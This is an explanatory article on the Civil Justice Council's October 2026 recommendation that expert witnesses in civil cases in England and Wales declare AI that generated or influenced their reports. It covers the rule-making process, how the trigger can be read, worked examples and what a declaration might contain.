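# The Civil Justice Council's 2026 recommendation that expert witnesses declare their use of AI

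## Expert evidence in civil cases and the origins of the recommendation

At the end of October 2026 the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the statutory body that reviews civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that expert witnesses declare any AI that generated or influenced the substantive content of their reports. The declaration would have to give the court and the opposing party enough detail to test the evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), a news account of the CJC's final report. The recommendation is not yet law, because the CJC cannot make rules and the committee that can has not yet written one to put it into effect. The proposal applies only to civil cases; the criminal and family courts have their own procedural rules.

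### Witnesses, reports and the rules that govern them

Most witnesses in a civil case are witnesses of fact, who tell the court what they saw, heard or did. A driver might describe the collision, or a buyer might describe what the seller promised. These witnesses generally may not offer opinions, but expert witnesses may, because they have specialist knowledge without which a judge cannot form a sound opinion. An expert might be an orthopaedic surgeon, a structural engineer or a forensic accountant. The surgeon never saw the collision but can say whether it probably caused the claimant's back pain, and how long the pain will last.

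A party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR), the rules that govern civil cases in England and Wales. The judge may order the two sides to share a single expert. Solicitors then send the expert instructions and documents. The expert examines the patient, the building or the accounts and writes a report addressed to the court. The other side receives a copy and may put written questions. Where each side has its own expert, the judge often directs the two to meet and list the points on which they agree and disagree. In a large trial, opposing counsel may cross-examine the expert in person, but in smaller claims the judge usually has only the written report, so nobody may get the chance to ask how it was prepared if it doesn't say.

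Witnesses of fact and expert witnesses both sign a statement of truth. A witness of fact briefly confirms that they believe the facts in their statement to be true. The expert's version is longer because an opinion is not true or false in quite the way a fact is. Under the wording in paragraph 3.3 of Practice Direction 35 (PD 35), the expert distinguishes facts within their own knowledge from other facts, and confirms that the opinions are their true and complete professional opinions. Anyone who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court.

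The CPR, the practice directions and official guidance differ in legal force. The CPR are legislation, made by the Civil Procedure Rule Committee under powers that date from the Civil Procedure Act 1997. Lord Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court judge, traced the committee to section 2 of that Act in a speech in May. A practice direction adds detail to a part of the CPR. Parties must follow it too, but the rule prevails if the two conflict. The official guidance on instructing experts in civil claims, which dates from 2014, has less force. PD 35 expects experts and solicitors to have regard to it, but departing from it does not in itself break a rule. A declaration would therefore bind experts more strongly if it were written into the CPR or PD 35 than if it appeared only in the guidance.

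### Generative AI and the warning in Ayinde

The CJC is mainly concerned with generative AI, which produces text, images or video in response to a user's prompt. Text generators predict likely sequences of words from patterns in a very large body of writing, and a likely sequence can be false. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, describes the resulting "hallucinations" as "plausible but entirely false information". In legal work, the familiar example is a citation, complete with names and a date, to a case that does not exist.

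The English High Court dealt with fabricated case law in 2025, in Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey, EWHC 1383 (Admin). City AM's *How can we trust the justice system when AI is hallucinating evidence?* reports "dire consequences for the legal advisors". Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division, accepted that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, but said its use needs oversight and a regulatory framework to maintain public confidence in the courts. Her judgment also listed what a court can do when given false material. The interim report of the Civil Justice Council's working group, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), repeats the list: the judge may admonish the lawyer publicly, order costs (including against the lawyer personally), strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings.

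Ayinde was about lawyers' citations, and it carries over to experts only in part. Anyone with access to a law library can discover that a case does not exist, and an invented journal article in a medical report is just as easy to catch. It is much harder to notice that a chatbot, rather than the surgeon, inferred from 800 pages of medical notes that a claimant's back pain began before the accident. The interim report similarly notes, about lawyers' use of AI, that errors and biases from training data may be harder to identify than hallucinations. Checking citations, which is most of what Ayinde requires in practice, would do little to reveal either problem.

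### How the working group came to cover experts

The CJC advises the Lord Chancellor (the minister responsible for the courts), the judiciary and the rule committee, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *AI in the Courtroom* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Spencer West, traces the CJC to the same 1997 Act as the rule committee. The CJC's statutory functions include keeping civil justice under review and considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient.

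The Civil Justice Council (CJC) agreed to set up a working group on AI and court documents at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025. *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the project's web page, names Lord Justice Birss (Sir Colin Birss), then Deputy Head of Civil Justice, as chair and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, as deputy chair. The other members came from the CJC, the Bar Council and the Law Society, which represents solicitors. None of the listed members sat as a representative of expert witnesses.

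The Civil Justice Council's project was not originally about expert witnesses. Under its first terms of reference, the working group was to consider whether rules were needed to govern the use of AI "by legal representatives" in preparing court documents. Those documents included expert reports, but only so far as lawyers helped prepare them, so an expert who asked a chatbot to draft a conclusion fell outside the group's remit. The group could make its recommendation only because the terms were amended, at its request, to cover experts' own use of AI as well.

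The Civil Justice Council's interim report partly explains why experts seemed worth including. It cites a survey published in November 2025 by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, in which 20% of the 525 participating experts had used AI in their expert role. The figure is rough because it covers only people who chose to answer and, as quoted, does not separate light uses from heavy ones. Still, one in five is too many to dismiss, and the figure is now a year old. The Council also pointed to an American case in which an expert's AI-drafted report had put misinformation before a court, and worried that undisclosed use could put opposing experts on an unequal footing.

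The interim report came out on 17 February 2026. Consultation ran from that day until midnight on 14 April, according to the Civil Justice Council's response form, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents Consultation* (2026). The proposals already varied by type of document. Lawyers' documents would need no new rule if they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility. For trial witness statements, the lawyer would declare that AI had not generated the content. Experts would add to their statement of truth an explanation of any use of AI beyond administrative tasks (such as transcription, formatting and spelling), and would name the tools. The group deliberately left out some subjects, including judges' use of AI, the faking of evidence, and litigants in person (people conducting a case without a lawyer).

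In July the working group published an update on the responses. It found existing professional duties sufficient for lawyers' drafting, as Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026) reported. Respondents disagreed about whether witness statements needed new safeguards, and the group was still weighing whether statements of truth and cross-examination might be enough. It was further along on experts, for whom it backed "proportionate transparency", subject to finalisation. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), a law firm's note written largely for insurers, observed that no detailed proposals had emerged, but advised readers to expect experts to have to disclose how far they had used AI in research, analysis or drafting.

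The final report followed at the end of October 2026. Legal Futures covered it on 30 October, as did Local Government Lawyer in *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

### The 15 recommendations

The final report changes little for lawyers. Legal representatives and their regulators would remain responsible for AI in court documents, and Legal Futures reported that the CJC wants those regulators to explore joint guidance and include responsible AI use in professional training. A new practice direction would support this. Carolino (2026) explained in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the direction would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, give guidance on the sanctions for misuse, and deal with particular settings such as witness statements and disclosure (the stage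 at which the parties reveal relevant documents to each other). The report proposes only two new declarations. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substantive content of the statement. An expert may use AI in that way but would have to declare it, and the CJC wants the CPR amended and the guidance for experts revised to provide for this. The group mostly declined to add other duties. It rejected a general declaration for statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claim or defence) and for skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's legal submissions), and Local Government Lawyer noted that it also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to identify their AI tools. Parties would not need the court's permission before using AI to prepare material. Litigants in person remained outside the group's remit, but so many respondents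 raised them that the group asked the CJC and the rule committee to consider guidance for them urgently.

Experts are the only group for whom the CJC both accepts AI in the substance of a document and asks for an account of its use. Most of its recommendations rely on existing duties, and the declaration for witnesses of fact is meant to keep AI out of the substance of their evidence.

### Who must act before the declaration binds anyone

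The Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which handles both rules and practice directions, will next decide whether to adopt, alter or decline the CJC's proposal. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* covers its use of sub-committees and consultations in this process. If the committee amends the CPR, the change takes effect through a statutory instrument, a form of legislation that ministers can make without a new Act. A change to a practice direction needs a minister's approval. The guidance for experts is a separate document and must be revised separately.

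A recent narrow amendment about legal costs took about four months from decision to taking effect, according to the approved minutes of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee's July 2025 meeting (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025). The committee agreed to the amendment on 6 June, then found that one phrase needed more work, settled the wording outside the meeting, and included it in the summer update to take effect on 1 October. An expert's declaration raises harder drafting questions, beginning with what counts as "influenced", and the committee may well want to consult on them. Changes to the CPR usually start in April or October, so a start in April 2027 would be quick.

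As of early December 2026, the committee appears to have announced no draft, consultation or timetable for the AI proposals. The Master of the Rolls, the senior judge in charge of civil justice, chairs the committee by statute, according to the minutes of its May 2025 open meeting (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025). Sir Geoffrey Vos held that office and also chaired the CJC when the final report came out, and Legal Futures described Birss as the incoming Master of the Rolls. Birss, who led the working group, is thus in line to chair the committee that will decide on its proposals. This may help them, though he would still have to persuade the other members.

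Northern Ireland, a separate jurisdiction, has moved faster. Irish Legal News' *NI* reported that the Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, had issued a practice direction on AI for all civil proceedings there, which Keers, in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, dates to 23 November 2026. It is separate from the practice direction that the CJC wants and has no force in England and Wales.

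In early November, the judge Joanna Smith told Bond Solon's expert witness conference that experts in England and Wales should start disclosing their use of AI now, and warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported the speech, but "instructs" is too strong, since a judge speaking at a conference can only give advice. Smith said experts should check when they take on a case whether they may use AI at all, because data protection, intellectual property or regulatory rules may prevent it. If their instructions don't mention AI, they should raise any intended use with the solicitors first.

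## When an expert would have to declare AI use

Under the recommendation, an expert would have to declare the use of AI where it has "generated or influenced the substantive content" of the report, in the wording given by Local Government Lawyer. An expert who used a chatbot during the case would have to declare it only if its output became part of, or changed, the facts, analysis, reasoning or opinions that the expert puts before the court.

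### Generated, influenced and substantive content

"Generated" is the easiest of the three terms. AI generates content when it produces words, figures or images that appear in the expert's report. If a surgeon pastes in a chatbot's paragraph on how long a claimant's back pain will last, AI generated that paragraph, even if the surgeon agrees with every word. The Civil Justice Council used the verb broadly in its interim report. For trial witness statements, it counted "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence as ways of generating content. Rephrasing may matter less for experts, since the court wants their opinion and is less concerned with who worded it.

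The requirement to declare has no upper limit on AI use, so it would cover a report written entirely by AI. Declaring this would not make the report acceptable. In June 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice, told an Expert Witness Institute conference that using AI for parts of a report was very different from using it to produce the whole report, which he considered unacceptable.

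"Influenced" covers AI that changes the substance of a report without supplying the words. For example, the surgeon might ask a chatbot what else could explain the pain, and it might suggest an inflammatory disease. If the surgeon then goes back to the blood tests and revises the opinion, AI has influenced the report's conclusion even though the surgeon wrote every word.

The word "influenced" can be read widely or narrowly. On the wide reading, AI influenced a report if the report would have been different in substance without it. On the narrow reading, AI influenced the report only if the expert relied on something it produced when settling a fact, a step in the reasoning or an opinion. For example, an expert might read and cite a study that an AI-assisted search engine put at the top of its results. The search counts as influence on the wide reading, because another engine might have led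 the expert to a different study, but probably not on the narrow one, because the expert relied on the study and not on the engine. It is unclear from press accounts of the final report which reading the CJC intends, and the answer to several of the hard examples depends on it.

"Substantive content" means what an expert tells the court in a report, as distinct from how the report looks. The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it is substantive. Changing "may have caused" to "caused" removes only two words but turns a possibility into a finding. Claimants in civil cases generally have to show that something is more likely than not, so that edit could decide the claim. Using software to renumber the paragraphs of a 40-page report alters every page without changing the substance.

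### How the test changed after the interim report

Under paragraph 8.2 of the interim report, experts would have had to explain every use of AI that was not administrative. Paragraph 2.9 counted grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software and similar uses as administrative, but only if the tool did not generate substantive content.

This was hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph, 8.1, in which the working group found it "difficult to see" why experts should necessarily disclose that they had used AI for research or to extract material from voluminous documents. Neither use is on the administrative list, so the group's proposal would have required experts to explain both. Experts would also find it hard to explain uses they had not noticed, and the group had observed, when discussing lawyers' documents, that AI was becoming so integrated into legal tools that it might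 soon be difficult to tell when somebody had used it.

In a passage about witness statements, quoted by Legal Futures, the final report focuses on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". It uses the phrase "functional, risk-based approach" to describe the new practice direction, which is mainly for lawyers. But Local Government Lawyer describes the proposed rules as a whole in similar terms, and the expert's declaration uses the same key words as the one for witnesses of fact. It is therefore reasonable to read the test for experts as functional too, meaning that whether an expert must declare AI use depends on what the AI did to the expert's report.

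The change narrows the duty in some cases. If an expert asked a chatbot for an outline, disliked it and started again from a blank page, the interim proposal would have required an explanation, because drafting an outline is not administrative. Under the final wording, the expert probably has nothing to declare, having kept none of the chatbot's work. The duty may be wider for transcription. The interim report named transcription as an administrative use, so an expert could have read it as excusing all transcription. A functional test excuses it only if the tool writes down what people actually said.

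"Risk-based" does not seem to add a further condition for declaring AI use. As reported, the trigger has no exception for slight or harmless influence, so an expert could not withhold a declaration merely because the risk seemed low. Risk more likely explains why the CJC limited the requirement to substantive uses, since a change to an expert's opinion can mislead a court in a way that a change to punctuation usually cannot.

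### What the consultation settled, and what counts as AI

The consultation asked respondents whether they agreed with the proposal for experts, whether they accepted the line between administrative and substantive uses, and whether the term "artificial intelligence" was clear enough for a rule. The working group's update on the responses, which the law firm Reed Smith dates to 30 June 2026, appears from published accounts to have been vague on all three questions. Neither Weightmans nor Local Government Lawyer reports how many responses there were or how many respondents agreed with the proposal for experts.

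The update gave more detail about the boundary, but only for witness statements. Respondents worried that AI could reshape or embellish evidence "in ways that may not be immediately apparent". This may be why the wording now includes "influenced" as well as "generated", since a rule limited to generated text would miss changes that leave no AI-written passage.

Bond Solon surveyed expert witnesses in 2025, before the consultation. According to *AI - the expectations for expert witnesses*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, the share of respondents who had used AI in their expert work had more than doubled from 9.31% the year before, and 89% of respondents wanted specific guidance. Most of those who had used AI did so for research. Others used it to rephrase their writing, check grammar and spelling, or calculate results from data. Of these uses, only the grammar and spelling checks would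 clearly not require a declaration, so the scope of the requirement matters to most experts who use AI.

The meaning of "AI" is also unsettled. The interim report described AI but did not define it. It referred to systems said to perform tasks requiring intelligence, "such as reasoning, problem solving and learning", and to generative AI in particular. It accepted that the technical scope of the term was open to significant debate, but suggested that the term might be clear enough for court rules. Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino mention no definition in their accounts of the final report. If the rule has none either, experts will have to decide for themselves what counts as AI. The term could cover many everyday tools. A 2026 lecture on family justice (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) pointed out that everyone already uses AI in search engines, predictive text and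 image recognition, often without realising it.

### Uses that fall outside the trigger

No court has applied the new wording, and the press accounts of the final report contain no worked examples. Anyone deciding whether an expert must declare a particular use of AI therefore has to rely on the wording itself and the interim report.

An expert would not have to declare using AI to correct grammar. The expert has already formed and written down the opinion, and the tool only fixes errors such as a wrong verb form or a misplaced comma. In Cornwall County Council v M, a family case heard in September 2026, the judge saw "no significant issue" with an expert's use of Microsoft Copilot to transcribe conversations and help with spelling and grammar, according to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments for court?* (2026). The exclusion applies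 only if the tool does no more than correct grammar. Many programs now offer to "improve" a whole paragraph with the same button that corrects spelling, and the new paragraph may sound more confident than the one the expert wrote. If the expert accepts a change from "consistent with" to "indicates", AI has influenced the opinion.

Accurate transcription falls outside the proposed requirement for the same reason. When a surgeon dictates findings, software types them, and the surgeon checks the text against memory or the recording, the facts and opinions are the same as if a human had typed them.

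### Uses that fall within it

Transcription is different when the tool fills in gaps. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, studied the AI tools that local authority social workers use to record and transcribe meetings. According to a summary of the problems by the Transparency Project, which explains family court cases to the public, the tools tend to fill in gaps, which can make a note inaccurate, and the authorities do not keep the original audio. A social worker who gives evidence months later may not recognise the written version of the meeting, especially if they did not review it at the time.

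The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found related problems when it interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the law firm Browne Jacobson's comment on that study, reports that transcription tools had introduced bias and hallucinations that care organisations were not fully assessing. The interviews show that these errors happen, but they don't measure how often.

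The same thing could happen to an expert in a civil case. Suppose a psychiatrist records an interview in which the claimant says, "I haven't slept properly since", followed by something inaudible, and the transcription tool fills the gap with "the accident". If the phrase reaches the report, AI has generated a fact that bears directly on whether the accident caused the insomnia. The psychiatrist would have to declare this but may not know it happened. Keeping the recording would help. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe, and JUSTICE wants standards for family cases to address the need to preserve it.

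An expert who works from an AI summary of several thousand pages of medical records would also have to declare it, because facts are substantive content and the summary determines which facts the expert sees. Suppose one line on page 2,300 records that the claimant saw a doctor about back pain three years before the collision. If the summary leaves it out, the expert may wrongly write that there was no relevant history and so attribute all the pain to the collision. Vos warned the Expert Witness Institute's conference that a language model becomes more likely to miss the point as the amount of material grows.

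The interim report's remark about voluminous documents suggests that a declaration may not be needed, but it came with the caveat that non-disclosure could sometimes put erroneous evidence before the court. The accounts of the final report mention no exemption for extraction. An expert who reads all the records and uses the AI summary only to find the right page has a better argument for not declaring it.

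An expert would also have to declare the use of AI to write code for a damages model, even if none of the code appears in the report, because the code produces a figure that is part of the expert's analysis. For example, a forensic accountant might be valuing lost profits of £200,000 a year for five years, with a discount rate of 5% because money received later is worth less today. If the code treats each year's profit as arriving at the end of the year, the loss is worth about £866,000. If it treats the profit as arriving at the start, the loss is about £909,000. Unless the accountant specifies the timing, the AI has to choose, so an assumption that nobody discussed can change the claim by about £43,000. Specifying the timing and checking the arithmetic by hand removes most of the danger, but the accountant would still have to declare the AI use because it helped to produce the figure. Code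 that only sets the colours of a chart would not need to be declared, because it is formatting.

An expert may not know that an assistant has used AI. For example, a junior accountant might ask a chatbot to sort invoices into genuine and suspicious, then hand over the list without mentioning the chatbot. As Local Government Lawyer words the recommendation, the need for a declaration depends on the content of the report, regardless of who typed the prompt. The report therefore needs a declaration, but the expert who signs it doesn't know that. Experts would have to ask everyone who contributed whether they had used AI, and for what. It is less clear how a court should treat an expert who asked and received a false answer.

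### Uncertain uses

Literature searches are the most important uncertain case, because most of the AI users in Bond Solon's survey used it for research. If an expert asks a chatbot what the studies show and builds its answer into the report, the expert would plainly have to declare it. If the tool only returns a list of papers, and the expert reads them and forms a view, the answer depends on what "influenced" means. A good reason to exempt such searches is that the other side can read the same papers and test the opinion against them. But the other side cannot tell from the report which papers the tool missed. If an expert relied on one AI search and it missed the leading contrary study, the search helped to shape the opinion.

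The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from another professional body for experts, helps only a little here because it classifies uses by risk, while the CJC's trigger depends on their effect on content. The guidance sorts uses into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited, as New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026) reports. Its list of possible uses, quoted by The Transparency Project, includes "self-education", in which an expert has AI explain a technical concept. An engineer who reads such an explanation of an unfamiliar alloy and then checks it in a textbook might fairly call the use harmless, but the explanation may still have influenced what the engineer wrote.

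It is unclear whether an established image-analysis or valuation tool counts as AI. There is little doubt that such tools generate substantive content. For example, software that measures the narrowing of a spinal canal on a scan produces a number that goes into the report. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, lists medical diagnostics, forensic analysis and financial modelling among the fields in which experts use AI.

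Two programs might value the same house at £412,000 by different methods. One is a calculator that multiplies the floor area by a price per square metre that the surveyor types in. The other has learned from thousands of past sales, so it fits the interim report's reference to systems that learn, though it is not generative AI, which was that report's particular concern. A supplier could replace the first method with the second in a routine update without the surveyor noticing. A familiar tool can shape an opinion as much as a new one can, so under a functional test it would matter little that surveyors have trusted their software for years, though they might reasonably object to declaring it on that ground.

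Whether an expert must declare a chatbot's critique of a finished draft depends on what the expert does next. If the chatbot identifies a calculation error and the expert corrects it, AI has influenced the content on either reading. If the expert considers every criticism and changes nothing, there is probably nothing to declare. The answer is less clear if the expert keeps the opinion but adds a paragraph, in their own words, to address a weakness the chatbot identified, because the report's reasoning has changed even though its conclusion has not. It is also unclear if the expert was wavering between two opinions until the chatbot's response supported the draft. That response may have settled the expert's opinion, but comparing drafts would not reveal this because the text would be unchanged.

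### Does "influenced" have a limit?

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as "influencing" a witness's evidence. This objection to the word also applies to experts, and may be stronger for them, because research is a normal part of their job.

Vagueness matters more in a signed declaration than in general advice, because an inaccurate declaration could attract sanctions. Emilie Jones, a litigation specialist, made this point about the interim proposals in February, in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*. She said the people making a declaration must understand precisely what it requires, and its terms should not be "too wide, generic, or inflexible". The interim proposals at least gave experts a list of excluded uses.

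An expert who isn't sure whether a use of AI must be declared can declare it and explain it. Doubt is a bigger problem for a witness of fact, who would have to declare that AI had no influence on the substance. But if every cautious expert declares every search, nearly all reports will carry a declaration and judges will stop reading them. Vos told the same conference that much AI use is already invisible and uncontroversial, such as AI-generated search summaries and translation tools, and said this was why the interim report excluded administrative uses. Neither example is on the interim report's list of administrative uses, and the final wording, on its wide reading, could require experts to declare both.

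The best argument for the CJC's approach is that a list of tools would go out of date almost at once. A list also could not distinguish between uses of the same tool. Copilot can transcribe an interview, correct a sentence and draft an opinion. A rule that listed Copilot would require experts to declare all three uses, while exempting it would let them leave even a drafted opinion undeclared. A rule based on what the software did to the report can treat the three uses differently, and will still work when Copilot has been replaced.

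That is a convincing reason not to list tools, but a test that lasts for decades can still be vague about where influence stops. The narrow reading would remove much of the difficulty, because experts usually know what they relied on but can rarely know what they would have written otherwise. The rule committee could adopt that reading by defining "influenced" in terms of reliance in the rule itself. Worked examples would also help. The Expert Witness Institute reports that the CJC wants good practice guidelines on AI added to the 2014 guidance for experts, but if the examples appeared only there, an expert who followed them could still face an argument that the rule required more.

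## What the declaration would have to say

The declaration would have to let the court and the other parties test the expert's evidence "effectively", according to the final report, as quoted by Legal Futures. In practice, an opposing expert should be able to tell from the declaration what the AI did and what to check.

Courts in England and Wales rely on opponents to find the faults in each other's evidence. Birss (2025), in *Lord Justice Birss speech to Expert Witness Institute Annual Conference 2025*, called this the fundamental tool for identifying error, and added that it works only if the challenge is effective. He thought poor expert evidence that nobody properly challenges was much rarer than unnecessary expert evidence, but still important. Undeclared AI use could let more poor evidence go unchallenged, because an opponent who doesn't know that software extracted an expert's figures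 has little reason to look for the mistakes such software makes.

Published accounts of the final report give no set wording, minimum length or compulsory items for the declaration. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to decide these.

### Method and appropriateness

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, gave the fullest public description of the declaration's contents in her November speech to expert witnesses. According to So, she said the group envisaged that a declaration "may include" the method used, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, "exceptionally although not always", the tool. The word "may" suggests that none of these is compulsory in every case.

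The method is the part of the declaration most useful to an opponent. It covers what the expert gave the AI, what the AI did with it and what the expert did with the result. Suppose an engineer uses AI to measure cracks in 300 photographs of a wall. If the other side's engineer knows this, they can check some of the measurements against the wall and look for cracks that shadows might have hidden in the photographs. If the report gives only a table of crack widths, they may assume that somebody measured the cracks by hand.

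Smith did not say whether the method includes the expert's checks. It should, because an opponent can't judge how far to trust an output without knowing whether anyone compared it with the original material. Existing professional guidance is similar. According to Simmons & Simmons, experts should be able to explain an AI system's limitations and how they validated its outputs, and should disclose any known biases.

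The declaration wouldn't always need to describe the expert's method in much detail. Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights* quotes Birss on an expert who uses AI only to find potentially relevant material among documents that the other party has already disclosed. He saw no need to disclose this, just as an expert wouldn't laboriously explain a word search. But he thought the search method could become relevant if the expert then said these were the only important documents in the collection. That claim would depend on what the search had missed, which the other party could not assess without knowing how the search worked.

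An expert who confirms that AI was appropriate makes a judgement that the other side can challenge. An opponent might accept that the engineer's software measures cracks well in good light but argue that it was unsuitable for photographs taken at dusk. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* summarises the Academy of Experts' guidance on how an expert might reach that judgement. Before using AI, experts should make sure that they are permitted to use it, decide what they want it for, and consider whether that use is lawful and appropriate and how risky it is. They should then choose a suitable tool and understand how it works.

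Simply confirming that the use of AI was appropriate would add little, since an expert who thought otherwise would presumably not have gone ahead. The expert's reasons would be more useful. The meaning of "appropriate" is also unclear. It could mean that the expert had permission to put the documents into the software, that the software was accurate enough for the task, or that others in the profession use it the same way. The drafters should say which they mean, because an opponent would test each differently.

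### Whether to name the tool

The Civil Justice Council's interim report would have required experts to identify the AI tools they used whenever they had to explain their use of AI. But the Council was unsure about a general rule, and asked respondents whether declarations should always identify the tool and, "If so, to what end?"

One suggested purpose of naming the AI tool was to verify that the expert or lawyer had used "a recognised and trusted AI model". Naming it can also help an opponent repeat the work. The interim report considered allowing parties to file machine translations of witness statements if they identified the tool, so that others could run the original through it. The same reasoning applies to an expert's valuation software. If the other side knows which program was used to value a house at £412,000, its surveyor can enter the same details and see whether they give the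 same figure, or look up the program's known faults.

Naming the tool could also show when two experts are less independent than they seem. If the claimant's and the defendant's surveyors both took their figures from the same program, their agreement is weaker support for the valuation than it appears. The court would not learn this from reports that described the method accurately but left out the program's name.

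The main argument against naming the tool is that it might then seem to take over responsibility for the content, which the working group called undesirable. A reader who sees a figure attributed to a well-known product may trust the product and not ask whether the expert checked the figure. The working group raised this concern about legal representatives, and the concern is weaker for experts, who must confirm that the opinions in the report are their own. An engineer who names the laboratory that tested a concrete sample still has to defend the conclusions drawn from the test. The declaration could address the concern by having experts confirm that they take responsibility for any AI output they adopt.

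A better objection is that an opponent often learns little from the AI tool's name. Suppliers update their software and may offer several models under one brand, so a name without a version and a date may not identify what the expert used. Even with all three, a generative model can give different answers to the same question. The name also doesn't show whether the expert checked the output, which usually matters more.

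Requiring experts to name their AI tool only in exceptional cases is consistent with the rest of the final report, which, according to Local Government Lawyer, would not generally require lawyers to name their tools either. But the CJC is asking for less than some professional guidance does. Simmons & Simmons write that experts should explain why they chose a particular tool and exactly how they used it, which is hard to do without naming it.

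In the reported remarks, Smith does not explain what would make a case exceptional. A sensible test would be whether the other side can check the result without knowing which tool produced it. The accountant would not have to name the program, because anyone with the invoices can check a figure that AI copied from them. The surveyor would have to name it if the valuation came from a model trained on thousands of past sales, because the other side may have no way to test that valuation except through the model itself.

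### An invented example with 1,200 invoices

The following case and declaration are invented. A forensic accountant has to calculate how much a builder overcharged a hotel. The evidence includes 1,200 scanned invoices, and the accountant uses AI to copy the date, invoice number and total from each into a spreadsheet. The accountant then picks 100 of the scans at random, compares them with the spreadsheet by hand and finds 2 wrong totals. A short declaration might read:

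> I used AI to extract the date, invoice number and total from the 1,200 scanned invoices in Appendix C. My calculation in section 6 relies on those totals. I selected 100 scans at random and compared each with the extracted figures. Two totals were too high, by £18 and £240, and I corrected them. I have not checked the other 1,100 by hand. I considered AI appropriate for this task because the invoices are typed and anyone can compare a figure with its scan. AI did not generate or influence any other substantive content in this report.

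The opponent can use this to estimate how many errors remain. Two errors in 100 invoices is a rate of 2%, which suggests the AI made about 24 errors across all 1,200. The accountant has corrected two, which leaves about 22 among the unchecked invoices.

That estimate is uncertain because another random 100 might have contained no errors, or five. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples. The standard exact method gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 7%, or about 3 to 84 errors in the 1,200 invoices. The upper end is 7% because, if the true rate were that high, only about one random sample in 40 would contain two or fewer errors. Even a sample with no errors would have been consistent with up to about 43 in the full set.

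Whether 84 errors would matter depends on their size. If they were all like the two in the sample, they would add at most about £20,000 to the total, which might be trivial in a claim for £3 million but serious in a claim for £60,000. But a sample of 100 can easily miss a rare, large error. If the AI missed a decimal point and read £1,450.00 as £145,000, that mistake alone would add £143,550. The opponent might ask whether the accountant also checked the largest invoices, or compared the overall total with the hotel's bank payments.

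The declaration also shows that the accountant sampled from the scans. If the accountant had picked 100 rows of the spreadsheet instead, the check could not have found an invoice the AI had skipped, because a skipped invoice has no row. Checking the first 100 invoices would have been just as misleading if those were clean and the later ones were faint photocopies.

None of this shows that the accountant did anything wrong. At two minutes an invoice, checking the sample would take a little over three hours, while checking all 1,200 would take 40 hours. The court may well think the sample proportionate. If the other side disagrees, it has the scans and can check another 100 invoices.

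If the declaration says only "AI was used", the opponent cannot tell whether AI copied the totals, decided which charges were excessive or wrote the conclusion. They also don't know how many invoices it handled or whether anyone checked them, so they can't estimate an error rate. Naming the software would hardly help. A judge might discount the whole report because of the declaration, or ignore the declaration, without a good basis for either.

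### Where the wording would go

The interim report proposed putting the requirement in paragraph 3.3 of PD 35, which sets out the expert's statement of truth, but described the change in two slightly different ways. In the body of the interim report, the expert would have to explain the use of AI and identify the tools. In the consultation questions, the statement of truth would confirm "that the expert's report identifies and explains" any AI used, which would let the expert give the explanation elsewhere in their own report.

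That version would fit the existing form better. The statement of truth is a fixed text, published by the Ministry of Justice, that every expert copies. In it, experts confirm that they have "made clear" which facts are within their own knowledge, but they identify those facts in the body of the report. They could confirm in the same way that they had declared any AI use that needed declaring. The explanation, which might run to several paragraphs, could go next to the analysis it concerns. Paragraph 3.2 of PD 35, which lists what a report must contain, would be a natural place to require this explanation.

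The warning about contempt covers dishonest statements anywhere in the report, so moving the explanation out of the statement of truth would not make it safer to lie. An accountant who falsely claimed to have checked 100 invoices would face the same risk whether the claim appeared on the last page or in an appendix.

The committee has a recent precedent for changing the form. The 122nd update to the practice directions introduced a new statement of truth for experts from 1 October 2020 (Berney-Edwards, *Change to the Statement of Truth in Civil Proceedings*). The committee could introduce the AI declaration the same way, or it could put a short duty in Part 35 itself and leave the details to PD 35. The second option would make the duty more prominent and keep the details where they are easier to update.

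Accounts of the final report differ on whether the disclosure rule belongs in the 2014 guidance. So's account describes the rule as part of the amended guidance, but Carolino and the Expert Witness Institute both treat the declaration as separate. Their version is more plausible, because guidance would be a weak place for a compulsory declaration. The guidance could still usefully include specimen declarations, including one for a simple extraction task and one for a valuation model.

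### Prompts, outputs and logs

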